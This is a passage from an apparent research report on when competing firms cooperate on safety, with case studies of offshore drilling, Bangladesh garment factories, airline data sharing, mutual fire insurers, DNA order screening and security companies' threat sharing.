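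The blog Bud's Offshore Energy compared the Center's reports for 2020 to 2024 with federal records. The Center counted three deaths, while the government counted 12 work-related ones. Most of the difference probably comes from accidents at companies that did not belong to the Center. In 2022, for instance, five people died at non-members' facilities and the Center reported none. But the blog also found that the Center had left out a 2024 death that occurred during work for a member.

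Nobody has measured how much safer the Center has made drilling. In 2023 the National Academies committee wanted to estimate the risk of another catastrophe but lacked the data to show a trend, so its members relied on their own judgement. They thought most of the industry was nearing the middle of a five-level scale of how well companies manage such risks, a considerable improvement since 2010. Several of the reasons they gave were federal requirements, including the compulsory safety systems and tighter rules on controlling wells.

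The former commissioners were also encouraged in 2013. Efstathiou's *Panel Report Card* reports that they called offshore drilling "much safer" and raised the industry's grade to B-. They had marked the industry down the year before because of three spills, and raised the grade partly because there had been no major spill since. Major spills may happen only once in decades, so a short period without one could easily be luck.

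### Sharing the equipment to stop a leak

The oil companies cooperated much more readily on containing a spill. In July 2010, just after the Macondo well was capped, four of the largest committed $1 billion to a non-profit, the Marine Well Containment Company. The company would keep equipment ready to collect up to 100,000 barrels of oil a day from a blown-out well up to 10,000 feet down. BP said it would join. A second group formed around Helix, a contractor that had helped at Macondo, and offered a smaller system that suited independent producers.

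None of this equipment existed when the well blew out. By 2013, companies in the Gulf had access to three capping systems, and BP had a fourth system of its own. Both groups were still operating when the National Academies reviewed them in 2023.

Free riding was less of a problem here. The Marine Well Containment Company let non-members use its equipment only if they paid for a service contract, whereas anyone can use the Center's guidance free. Federal rules also gave operators a reason to pay, because from late 2010 the regulator wanted proof that a company could contain a deepwater blowout before approving a new well. Scientific American's *Government and Industry Get So-So Grades on Oil Spill Prevention Efforts* credits the new regulations with prompting the industry to fund these bodies. The companies also did not have to let competitors inspect their rigs.

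Containment equipment limits the damage from a blowout but does not prevent one. The commission warned that both systems were designed for a repeat of Macondo. They could not have dealt with the 1979 Ixtoc blowout off Mexico, where the rig collapsed onto the well. The commission also feared that the companies would stop investing, as they had before. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, the industry set up the Marine Spill Response Corporation and promised large sums for research into cleaning up spills. The commission found that those commitments "were soon forgotten as memories dimmed".

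### Two fires and an unsigned agreement

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises textile factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. On 24 November, a fire at the Tazreen Fashions factory near Dhaka, Bangladesh, killed at least 112. Both factories made clothes for foreign companies. Although the disasters were highly visible, the brands and retailers that bought from such factories set up no joint programme in response.

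Unions and labour groups had already drafted and offered companies a binding agreement on Bangladeshi factories, which provided for independent inspections and required buyers to help pay for repairs. At a meeting in Dhaka in 2011, Walmart's representative objected that this was not financially feasible, according to minutes that Bloomberg later reported. PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, signed in March 2012, and the German retailer Tchibo followed that September. But the agreement would take effect only if four companies signed.

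A threshold like this should make signing less risky, because nobody has to pay until enough competitors have agreed. But the threshold still depends on companies expecting others to sign. Two days after the Rana Plaza collapse, Alford (2013) noted in *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights* that labour groups had spent months urging retailers to accept a binding agreement. Five months after Tazreen, the agreement still had only two signatures.

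### Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed at least 1,134 people. The global union federations IndustriALL and UNI revived the draft agreement and gave brands until 15 May to sign. H&M, the largest buyer of Bangladeshi clothes, agreed on 13 May, although it had no orders in the building. Alford (2013) reported in *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* that Marks & Spencer, Tesco, Sainsbury's and Benetton had also joined by the deadline. More than 200 companies eventually signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh.

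The simplest explanation is the number of deaths, about ten times as many as at Tazreen. Rana Plaza was also the third such disaster in under eight months, so brands could no longer easily blame each one on a single bad factory. The death toll probably explains why they wanted to act, but not how they could agree on a detailed and costly contract in three weeks, which would have been very hard without a draft. H&M's decision also changed what other companies could expect, because a smaller retailer that signed after 13 May knew that its biggest competitor in Bangladesh would be paying too.

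Rana Plaza collapsed only five months after the Tazreen fire, so brands had little time to respond to Tazreen alone. The Ali Enterprises fire in Pakistan allows a longer test. Brands and unions did not start a similar programme there until 2023, more than ten years after the fire, and they did so by extending the organisation that already existed for Bangladesh. This is fairly strong evidence that a disaster alone is not enough to make rival firms cooperate on safety.

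### A contract and a promise

Walmart, Gap and other North American companies refused to sign the Accord and in July 2013 set up their own programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The two programmes make a good comparison because they began within months of each other, in the same country and after the same disaster. LSE researchers say both had every member's suppliers independently inspected and robustly enforced repair plans.

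The Accord and the Alliance differed mainly in who could enforce a brand's commitments. Unions had signed the Accord and helped run it, with the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, as neutral chair. A union with a complaint against a brand could take it first to the Accord's own committee and then to binding arbitration. According to CCSI, a Columbia University research centre, this was the first global agreement between companies and unions to include such a procedure. Alford welcomed the Accord but criticised the way its arbitration clause was drafted. The Alliance had no such provision. IFSEC Insider quoted IndustriALL's general secretary, Jyrki Raina, who was not a neutral observer, calling the Alliance a "pale imitation".

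In 2016 the unions used their power to begin arbitration against two brands, which they accused of failing to make suppliers repair their factories on time. Both cases were settled. In the second settlement, announced in January 2018, the brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs.

Brands in the Accord also had to disclose which factories supplied them, and the Accord published each factory's inspection report and repair plan, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *The Accord on Safety*. Anyone could therefore check whether a factory had fixed its fire doors. If an owner refused to make repairs, the brands had to stop buying from that factory. Anner (2018) argues in *Binding Power* that these duties changed how buyers behaved and gave owners a powerful reason to renovate.

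### Similar repair rates

The figures do not show that the Accord's binding terms made its factories improve faster than those under the Alliance. NYU Stern's *Three years after Rana Plaza* found both programmes well behind schedule. The Accord had fully completed repair plans at 2 of its 1,667 factories, and the Alliance at 24, or 3 per cent of its total. These counts understate progress because they exclude any factory with even one fault left.

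Both programmes had largely caught up on repairs by the end of the decade. The Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93 per cent of repairs by the time it closed in 2018. The Accord's rate was 90 per cent in September 2019, according to the encyclopedia article *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*, and 254 of its factories had finished all their repairs. The programmes measured their own progress, and many factories supplied members of both, so small differences between the rates mean little. The Accord also had about twice as many factories to repair.

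Neither programme settled who should pay. NYU Stern found that factory owners seemed unable or unwilling to bear the whole cost, while foreign buyers were reluctant to share it and looked to development lenders instead. Anner describes a "sourcing squeeze" on suppliers that continued even as their buildings became safer.

The best evidence on workers comes from a randomised trial of one part of the Alliance's programme. The economist Laura Boudreau randomly selected some of 84 factories, and the Alliance enforced a legal requirement there for safety committees of workers and managers. Compliance with the law rose and measured safety improved slightly, with no sign that wages or productivity suffered. The gains were mostly at better-managed factories. The trial shows that pressure from buyers can work without the threat of arbitration, though it tested only safety committees, not the expensive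 structural repairs.

There is no similar trial of the programmes as a whole. NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza* concluded that the programmes had improved conditions in many factories but were not "panaceas". Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza worker safety has improved* reported building checks and clearer fire escapes, but also low wages and workers who were afraid to report problems.

### Which programme lasted

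The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, after slightly more than five years, so it only just meets the definition of durable cooperation used here. Some of its members moved to a smaller successor. The Accord was also due to last five years, but brands and unions renewed it in 2018, 2021 and 2023. In 2020, a local council that includes factory owners took over the Accord's inspections in Bangladesh, while the brands' commitments to the unions remained legally binding.

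As of September 2026, 300 brands had signed the International Accord, more than ever before. They buy from over 2,000 factories with 3.4 million workers in Bangladesh and Pakistan. The current agreement runs for three years and renews automatically for another three, and the Pakistani programme can now continue until the end of 2029, according to the International Accord's *Brands and Trade Unions Extend Pakistan Accord for Continued Worker Safety Improvements*. Some large buyers still have not joined. Just Style reported that the Clean Clothes Campaign had criticised IKEA and Decathlon for relying on their own, less rigorous audits.

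### Who could hold a company to its promise

The number of deaths does not predict how strong the safety arrangements were. The Ali Enterprises fire killed over 20 times as many people as Deepwater Horizon, but oil companies had two joint bodies within a year, while brands buying from Pakistan had none for a decade. The cost to the firms probably mattered more. BP's bill and the drilling halt threatened every oil company's profits, whereas a brand could move its orders to another factory.

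Even after a large shared loss, firms cooperated strongly only when somebody outside the industry could enforce it. Unions could take brands to arbitration, and the offshore regulator could refuse a drilling permit to a company that had no way to contain a blowout. Nobody had similar power over a driller that stayed out of the Center for Offshore Safety. Comparing the Accord and the Alliance suggests that outside enforcement may do more to keep an arrangement going than to speed up its early work. Both programmes got factories repaired while Rana Plaza was fresh in people's minds. Once attention faded, the unions still had a reason to demand the Accord's renewal, but the Alliance had no equivalent partner. With only two programmes to compare, though, this contrast could also come from differences between European and American retailers.

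Who had a plan ready also mattered. The API's voluntary 1993 standard became the basis of the compulsory 2010 safety rules, and the API itself set up the body that was meant to be independent of the API. In Bangladesh, the unions had a draft agreement ready, so brands in a hurry to respond signed one that gave unions the power to enforce it.

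## Near misses and smaller accidents: how airlines came to share safety data

Bhopal and Rana Plaza each killed more than a thousand people. If competitors cooperate only after events on that scale, an industry's customers and neighbours suffer great harm first. Near misses could prompt cooperation with much less harm, since they reveal many of the same dangers. American airlines now collect thousands of near-miss reports, in a system that some AI developers cite as a model. But most of the airlines' arrangements came after fatal crashes, and in 2025 a collision near Washington killed 67 people after years of recorded close encounters around the same airport.

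### Why people misread a near miss

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) found that people judge a near miss more by its good outcome than by what went wrong. They asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and escaped failure only by luck in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager whose mission failed.

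In further experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. Everyone saw data on past failures, but those who also read about near misses were more willing to take the risk. The same odds felt less dangerous to them, even if they did not think failure had become less likely.

A near miss should usually make people less confident that a procedure is safe. Suppose a landing procedure is equally likely to be sound, with one near miss in every 1,000 landings, or flawed, with one in every 100. After an uneventful landing, the chance that it is flawed falls only from 50 to 49.8 per cent. After a near miss, the chance rises to 91 per cent, because near misses are ten times as common under a flawed procedure. Someone who counts the near miss as another safe landing would instead become slightly more confident in the procedure.

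Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but took more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

These experiments tested individuals in invented situations, so they are only indirect evidence about companies. An airline has safety staff whose job is to treat near misses as warnings. But even an airline that learns the right lesson from a near miss may have no way to share it with other airlines.

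### A warning that reached only one airline

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington at night descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. They discovered the mistake after landing and reported it to the airline's new internal safety programme. United then warned all its pilots, but according to NASA's *ASRS*, there was no system for telling other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

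The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, recommended a national system for reporting incidents. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control, started one in 1975. But pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to run the system. NASA began doing so in April 1976.

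Anyone who works in aviation can send NASA a confidential report. Analysts remove identifying details, and the FAA may not use the report to punish the person who sent it unless it involves an accident or a crime. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) describes growth from 3,000 to 32,000 reports a year. By 2002 NASA had issued some 4,000 safety alerts and its monthly bulletin went to more than 80,000 people, so a warning like United's could now reach every airline.

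This reporting system showed that people in aviation would report their own mistakes if someone other than the regulator held the reports. It is not quite safety cooperation between rival firms, because individuals file the reports and the government pays for the system.

### The crashes of the mid-1990s

Airlines began working together much more closely after a series of crashes. AeroSafety World (2007) counts 13 major fatal accidents at US airlines between July 1994 and January 1997, with 841 deaths. ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing 110 people, and TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York that July, killing 230. A White House commission under Vice President Al Gore responded in February 1997 by calling for the fatal accident rate to be cut by 80 per cent within ten years.

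Airlines and manufacturers had already formed their own safety group. In 1997 they joined government agencies and unions in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which still operates. It has two chairs, one from industry and one from government. Each member sends a senior official with the authority to commit the organisation to specific actions. CAST cannot force anyone to act, but it expects members to support what they have agreed to.

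CAST first studied crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground, as on TWA 514. One team took ten well-documented accidents, reconstructed each chain of events and listed 106 measures that might have broken it. A second team estimated how much each measure would help and judged whether it was practical, considering its cost, how long it would take, whether the public would accept it and whether it could avoid lengthy rulemaking. This work led to eight projects, with detailed plans of who would do what and by when.

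CAST chose its priorities from a decade of accident records. It began with flights into terrain, landing accidents and loss of control, which killed the most people. The cargo hold fire on ValuJet 592 and the fuel tank explosion on TWA 800 had alarmed the public and helped bring the airlines together, but they did not determine what the team worked on.

CAST also estimated that its plan would cost industry and government $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year, by cutting the average cost of accidents from $90 to $32 a flight. Many of the measures may have been worth adopting whatever a company's rivals did, as with accident prevention at chemical plants. CAST had left out proposals that cost a lot for little extra safety, so its members never had to agree on the most expensive ones.

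### How airlines pool their flight data

Hank Krakowski, a United executive who had co-chaired CAST, told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) that crashes had become too rare to be a useful sample. The industry began to look for hazards in flights that had landed safely.

That October, the FAA and the airlines launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). Between four and 11 airlines took part at first, depending on the account. After a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, in 2009, killing 50 people, the FAA urged more airlines to set up the reporting programmes that supply the data. ASIAS had 44 members by 2013. McCollum later put the total at 46, covering more than 99 per cent of US airline operations, in *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*.

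In aviation, ASIAS comes closest to being a counterexample to the claim that rival firms cooperate on safety only after a visible disaster. Its founders created it because there were too few accidents to learn from. But they had already worked together in CAST for ten years, so the crashes of the 1990s may still have been an indirect cause.

The two main kinds of confidential data the airlines contribute are readings from aircraft recorders and employees' reports of safety problems, including their own mistakes. A committee from the airline, the union and the FAA reviews each employee report. If the committee accepts a report, nobody can use it to discipline the employee. The committee rejects reports that involve gross negligence, crime, drugs or alcohol, or deliberate falsification.

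Each airline removes its own name and those of its crew from its data, then sends the data to MITRE, which now also runs the car makers' PARTS project. MITRE combines the data with radar tracks, weather records and other sources. Airlines still own their data and cannot see their competitors' data directly, but each can compare its own performance with an anonymous industry average. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), a joint board of government, company and union representatives approves every analysis.

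An early study began because pilots were getting warnings about high ground in Northern California when they were in no danger. Pilots who get too many false alarms could start to ignore a real one. MITRE's analysts worked out what was setting off the warnings and found other places with the same problem. The board passed the findings to CAST, whose members agreed on three measures in 2009. By ASIAS's own account, 2014 was the first time CAST adopted measures based entirely on pooled data, with no earlier accident or incident. It did so after analysts noticed aircraft straying from their assigned departure routes.

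Confidentiality also keeps the data from the FAA's own safety inspectors. In a 2013 survey by the Inspector General's staff, 74 per cent of the inspectors and analysts who knew about ASIAS said that national trends from the confidential data would improve their oversight of airlines. The FAA had promised to make trends available for inspection guidance in 2010 but postponed this to 2015. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2021) found that inspectors still did not have national trends. Airlines might share less if inspectors could see more of the data, though anonymous national trends seem unlikely to expose any one company.

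### How much safer flying became

Estimates of how much safety improved over CAST's first decade range from 65 to 83 per cent, partly because they measure different things. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported a 65 per cent fall in fatal crashes. CAST's figure of 73 per cent is a modelled estimate of what the safety measures should achieve. Its own analysts scored past accidents by severity and estimated how much each measure would have reduced the risk of each one. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* gives the highest figure, an 83 per cent fall in the risk of death between 1998 and 2008.

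Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Duke (2003), in *Safer Skies*, notes that the government measured its target against the accident rates of 1994 to 1996, which were unusually bad. If an industry normally has two fatal accidents a year and the baseline years average four, a return to normal looks like a 50 per cent improvement even if nobody has done anything.

The FAA credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". The effects of these are hard to separate. For instance, improved terrain-warning equipment was one of CAST's measures, but the FAA also required it. As with INPO, nearly every company took part, so there is no good comparison group.

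For almost 16 years after the Colgan crash of February 2009, no US passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person.

### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a PSA Airlines jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

ASIAS analysts then searched radar data from October 2021 to December 2024. They found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. That was 1.6 per cent of the airport's commercial flights. Many of the encounters were probably routine, since pilots who can see each other may fly closer than the usual limits. But in 85 cases the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Pilots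 had also filed about 18 reports a year of close calls with helicopters there.

NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives several reasons why nobody had acted on this evidence. Before the collision, ASIAS relied largely on data from cockpit systems that tell pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. By that measure, Reagan National looked ordinary, ranking 114th of 257 airports. But the systems do not give these instructions to aircraft descending below 900 feet, so they missed encounters close to the runway. ASIAS had identified some risk farther out. It also had access to radar data that would have revealed more, but nobody routinely checked them for close encounters.

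The Army did not take part in ASIAS, and its own reporting system contained no near misses from the area. Helicopter operators often did not know they had set off an airliner's warning system, and one changed its procedures after finding out. PSA took part but could not see the radar data, and it waited three to six months for the information it did receive.

The FAA had far more information. Its software flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The staff who reviewed them mostly checked whether anyone had broken the rules, and they classified none as a near midair collision. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told reporters that the FAA could have used the data at "any time", according to FlightGlobal.

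Local controllers had also warned the FAA directly. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or removing that part of the helicopter route, and they repeated the advice in later years. The route allowed a helicopter near the riverbank to pass about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal approach to one runway. The FAA did not adopt the proposal. The controllers also asked it to mark dangerous areas as "hotspots" on pilots' charts, but it refused because the term referred only to hazards on the ground. The FAA removed that section of the route within about six weeks of the collision.

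The NTSB described a "make it work" attitude that had become routine in the control tower. This resembles what Dillon and Tinsley found, since every safe landing could reassure people that the arrangement worked. But misreading near misses cannot be the whole explanation, because the local controllers understood the danger and said so, and the people with the power to change the route did not act.

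The airlines had cooperated by pooling their data, but they could not move a helicopter route. The same data-sharing system helped reduce a collision risk in Denver, where aircraft were approaching parallel runways. In 2022 the FAA and the industry agreed on a new approach path that kept them farther apart. The effort took about ten years, but it did not follow a fatal accident.

### Why airlines do not compete on safety

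Airlines compete hard on fares and routes but seldom advertise that they are safer than their rivals. Such a claim would remind passengers that aircraft crash, and the accidents of the 1990s had hurt confidence in flying as a whole. Airlines also use many of the same aircraft and airports, so a warning about a difficult landing approach is useful to competitors and reveals almost nothing about the sender's business. Premium on Safety (2013), a newsletter for pilots, reported that it was not unusual for direct competitors to work together on such problems.

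Some of this attitude is older than the data-sharing arrangements. The Flight Safety Foundation, an industry-supported non-profit whose research CAST later used, dates from the 1940s. But the attitude was not strong enough to get United's warning to TWA in 1974. After running its reporting system for 25 years, NASA still thought companies might suppress safety information that put them at a competitive disadvantage.

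The norm of sharing safety data among airlines was probably weak at first and grew stronger as sharing became less risky. Airlines still remove their names before handing over data, and CAST's members may not pass on sensitive information without its owner's permission. They would not need these precautions if they fully trusted their rivals and their regulator. An industry may therefore be able to start sharing safety data before its members trust one another, if they all trust whoever holds the data.

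## Cooperation without a disaster: insurers, DNA makers, security firms and vaccine makers

Airlines began pooling flight data after a long series of fatal crashes, so their case can't show whether rivals would cooperate on safety without a disaster. Four other groups of companies offer a better test. Textile mills began insuring one another in 1835, DNA manufacturers agreed in 2009 to screen their orders, computer security companies set up a data exchange in 2014, and vaccine makers made a joint promise in September 2020. None was responding to a recent accident in its own industry, though some acted after an earlier scare.

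### A dispute over premiums

Zachariah Allen fitted his woollen mill in Providence, Rhode Island, with fire doors and other protection, and in 1835 he asked his insurer for a lower premium. According to Hagley's *Here's a Vault post for all the savvy shoppers out there*, a museum's note on an old insurance map, rates were then rising for all mill owners, regardless of their fire records. The insurer refused, and Allen persuaded other mill owners to form a mutual insurer of their own. FM, the company's modern successor, says the mutual accepted only factories that were good risks and returned any premiums left over at the end of each term.

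Members of a mutual insurer pay for one another's fire losses. A similar company in Boston, founded in 1850, collected $33,320 in cash premiums in its first two years. It insured single properties for up to $30,000, so one total loss could have used up nine-tenths of that money. If the cash ran out, the members had to pay more.

The founding of the mutual is good evidence that rivals can start to cooperate without a disaster. Allen's quarrel with his insurer was about price, and it almost certainly came before New York's famous fire of 1835, which did not break out until 16 December. That fire destroyed the city's business district and bankrupted 23 of its 26 fire insurers, according to the historian Dalit Baranoff.

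However, the early mutuals did less for safety than one might expect. In *The Prevention of Loss by Fire*, Atkinson (1900) described inspections before 1878 as "desultory", with a company officer visiting about once a year. Automatic sprinklers existed but got little attention. Atkinson became president of the Boston mutual in 1878, cancelled policies on mills that could not meet a proper standard, and helped set up quarterly inspections. Around 1880 he told the other insurers that sprinklers must become a condition of cover, but two firmly opposed this. Installing sprinklers everywhere took another 20 years.

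By that time there had been several disasters. The great fires of Chicago in 1871 and Boston in 1872 together bankrupted 100 insurers, and a fire at the Granite Mill in Fall River, Massachusetts, killed more than 20 people in 1874, many of them children. Six of the New England mutuals on Atkinson's list opened in the five years after the Boston fire, compared with three in the five years before 1873. The disasters probably helped the mutuals grow, and may have made owners more willing to pay for sprinklers. But Atkinson said the rules became stricter because mills were getting larger and taller, their machines ran faster, and mineral oil and electricity brought new dangers. He thought the mutuals would collapse unless protection improved too.

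### How a rival's carelessness becomes a cost

Suppose 100 mills insure one another for $100,000 each. A careful mill has a 0.5 per cent chance of burning down in a given year, and a careless one has a 2 per cent chance. If all are careful, expected losses are $50,000 a year, or $500 a mill. If ten are careless, expected losses rise to $65,000, or $650 a mill, so each careful owner pays an extra $150 a year because of the careless ones.

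But an owner who skips precautions pays only $15, a hundredth of the $1,500 this adds to the group's expected losses. If the precautions cost $1,000 a year, skipping them is still tempting. This is moral hazard again, since the other members bear nearly all of the loss.

Sharing losses gives the other 99 owners a reason to inspect the careless mill, though it doesn't make anyone careful by itself. Once those owners know about the problem, they can charge that mill the full $1,500 or threaten to stop insuring it. Either could make spending $1,000 on precautions worthwhile for the mill's owner.

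Atkinson's company used both methods. Paper mills had far more than their share of fires, so the company raised their rates while owners corrected faults in their buildings. The owners also got a mutual insurer of their own, where they served as directors and learned how to protect a mill. Over the following decade, the Boston company had no paper mill loss above $5,000.

The mutuals also paid for research that no single mill had much reason to fund. Atkinson tabulated the causes of past fires and found that broken lanterns were a prominent one. Inspectors could not find one safe lantern in use, and it took five years to develop a good, cheap one. An investigation of lubricating oils reduced fires and costs. Several members said that over the next two years they saved more on oil than they spent on insurance.

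RPS Online's *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)* traces the group's testing laboratories, founded in 1886, to what its inspectors had learned about the causes of fires. The mutuals eventually merged into one company, which is still in business after 191 years and insures about a third of the 1,000 largest US companies.

It is hard to say how many fires the mutuals prevented. They chose well-protected mills and dropped bad ones, so their losses would have been low even if inspections had achieved nothing. They also cared about property first. In 1860 the Pemberton Mill in Massachusetts collapsed and then burned, killing an estimated 88 to 145 people. Atkinson's account is about whether the insurers had to pay for a building that had collapsed before it caught fire.

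The method did not suit every kind of property either. In 1900 the factory mutuals covered only about 4 per cent of the country's insured property. Atkinson thought they could not safely insure buildings in crowded city districts, where a careful owner had no control over a dangerous neighbour.

### When insurance reduces harm

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives two conditions for insurance to make an industry safer. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.) First, something must already be making firms too careless. A company worth $1 billion, for example, has little reason to worry about the difference between a $2 billion accident and a $20 billion one, since either would bankrupt it. An insurance premium turns part of that remote loss into a yearly bill. Second, the insurer must monitor and improve its customers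 enough to outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates.

Mutuals tend to do best on the second condition. Their owners benefit directly from fewer accidents, understand the business, and can put pressure on one another. Insurers that specialise in one industry also do well. Competition can weaken insurers' safety efforts, because an insurer that spends money making a customer safer may lose that customer to a cheaper rival.

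Whether insurance makes firms safer also depends on the type of harm. Trout cites studies in which insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as leaking storage tanks, reduced accidents, while insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made firms less careful. Insurers also did badly with asbestos, where claims arrived decades after the exposure, too late for higher premiums to change what firms had done.

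The worst failures happen when avoiding blame is cheaper than preventing harm. Some cyber insurers, for instance, have hired lawyers who helped clients keep damaging findings secret. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if nobody can prove negligence, so it has less to gain from hiding evidence.

Trout applies the framework to frontier AI developers and proposes a law requiring the few leading ones to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for specified catastrophes. The law would bar them from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries, and government would encourage them to form a mutual, as nuclear operators did. Trout does not expect this to happen without a law. AI companies mostly lack the mill owners' reason for starting a mutual, because Allen and his friends already bought insurance and wanted it cheaper, whereas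 Trout expects the largest AI companies to insure themselves if they can.

### Screening orders for DNA

Researchers can send a genetic sequence to a supplier and receive the DNA by post. Someone could order part of a deadly virus this way. In 2006 a Guardian reporter had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) by EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists.

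In November 2009 five competing gene suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The five made 80 per cent of all synthetic genes, according to GEN, a biotechnology trade publication. They agreed to compare the full sequence of every gene order with a database of dangerous pathogens, check who the customer was, keep records and refuse suspicious orders.

No accident with synthetic DNA prompted the suppliers to screen orders. The most important earlier event was probably the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States. The letters contained bacteria grown from an existing laboratory strain, so order screening would not have stopped them and the public had no reason to blame DNA suppliers. They were not a visible disaster for this industry, but they made bioterrorism a much more familiar fear. Loke points to the new security laws that followed, and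 to a 2004 report on the misuse of biology, as signs that the government might regulate further. Loke says this arguably encouraged the suppliers to act.

The government was also directly involved. An executive at one supplier said in the founding announcement, ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, that the companies had consulted the FBI and the Departments of Homeland Security and State for over three years. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* adds that, before the companies acted, a policy report had recommended building screening systems.

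Drug companies, which bought a lot of DNA, also pressed their suppliers to screen because they had more to fear from bad publicity than the little-known suppliers did. A supplier that depended on these customers could lose more money by refusing to screen than by screening.

The government issued guidance only in 2010, and Loke notes that it was weaker than both standards the industry had already written. The threat of regulation alone doesn't easily explain why the companies agreed to do more than the government later asked, though in 2009 they could not have known how mild the guidance would be.

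The consortium has lasted 17 years and had 23 members by 2022. Before joining, a company must show that it can screen orders, but EBRC found no requirement for it to be retested later. Screening was still voluntary in the United States in February 2026, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI.

### The suppliers outside

The consortium's members hold most of the world's capacity to make genes, but market share is a poor measure of protection because a malicious buyer whom the members reject needs only one supplier that will fill the order without checking it. Suppliers outside the group also avoid the cost of having staff review suspicious orders, so they can charge less. This is the free-rider problem again, and here the free riders can also undo much of the protection that the members' screening provides.

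Membership does not guarantee good screening either. In a test that MIT researchers reported in 2024, nearly all the suppliers they approached shipped fragments of a dangerous virus, including most of the consortium members. Nobody has shown that the consortium has prevented an attack, and it would be hard to show because someone planning one might simply not place an order.

Government could use its own spending to get the remaining DNA makers to screen orders. In 2024 the White House drew up rules under which federally funded scientists would buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace them. Such a rule would copy what the drug companies had done, but it would cover many more customers.

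### Repairing a weakness before anyone exploited it

In October 2025, researchers from Microsoft and several other organisations reported in *Science* that common screening software could miss some harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. They had found the weakness two years earlier, working only on computers, and had privately told government officials and the industry.

DNA suppliers and software developers then worked together on a fix, and most of the affected software had it before the public heard about the problem. The improved software caught about 97 per cent of the designs the researchers thought most likely to be dangerous. The researchers restricted access to the most sensitive details when they published.

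Nobody is known to have exploited the weakness. The case is more encouraging than most of the near misses in aviation because the people who found the problem could reach nearly everyone able to fix it. The suppliers' cooperation since 2009 helped, because they already knew whom to call. The repair is evidence that an established group can respond to a warning, but weaker evidence that rivals with no such history would do the same.

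### Security companies that must give to receive

Companies that sell protection against hackers compete partly on what they know about new attacks. In 2014 Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks agreed to share some of that knowledge, and McAfee and Symantec soon joined them. Their group, the Cyber Threat Alliance, became an independent non-profit in 2017, with Cisco and Check Point as additional founding members.

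This kind of sharing invites free riding. Suppose it costs a company 1 to prepare its data for others, and the company gains 4 from a rival's data. If the rival shares with everyone, the company gets 4 by keeping its own data secret and 3 by sharing. As in the earlier two-firm game, both companies withhold their data and get nothing.

The Alliance changes this by requiring members to contribute. A company that keeps its data secret now gets 0, while one that shares with a contributing rival gets 3. A company that shares when nobody else does still loses 1, but each new member makes joining more attractive to the next, and four large companies were enough to get started.

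Members might also satisfy the rule by sending useless material. At first, each had to supply at least 1,000 malicious programs a day that were not already in a widely used public collection. The Alliance later adopted a scoring system that also rewards useful context, such as how attackers used a program, and members must earn a minimum score.

VirusTotal, which Google owns, also had trouble with free riders at about the same time. The service lets people check a suspicious file with dozens of competing security products. Some newer companies were using the results to improve their own products without contributing a scanner. In 2016 VirusTotal ruled that companies had to contribute one to keep receiving the others' results.

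Many alarming events happened before 2014. In late 2013, for instance, hackers stole details of about 40 million payment cards from the retailer Target. But attacks like this happened often, and the public mostly blamed the hackers and the companies they robbed. Security researchers had also been exchanging virus samples informally since around 1990. The founders of the Alliance had a commercial reason to go further, because no company sees every attack and customers buy the product that stops more of them.

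The Alliance has lasted well over five years, so it counts as durable. Its best-known success came in May 2018, when Cisco's researchers found that malicious software had infected at least 500,000 routers and storage devices in 54 countries. They briefed the other members before going public, giving these competitors time to prepare defences for their own customers. There is no good estimate of how many attacks such warnings have stopped.

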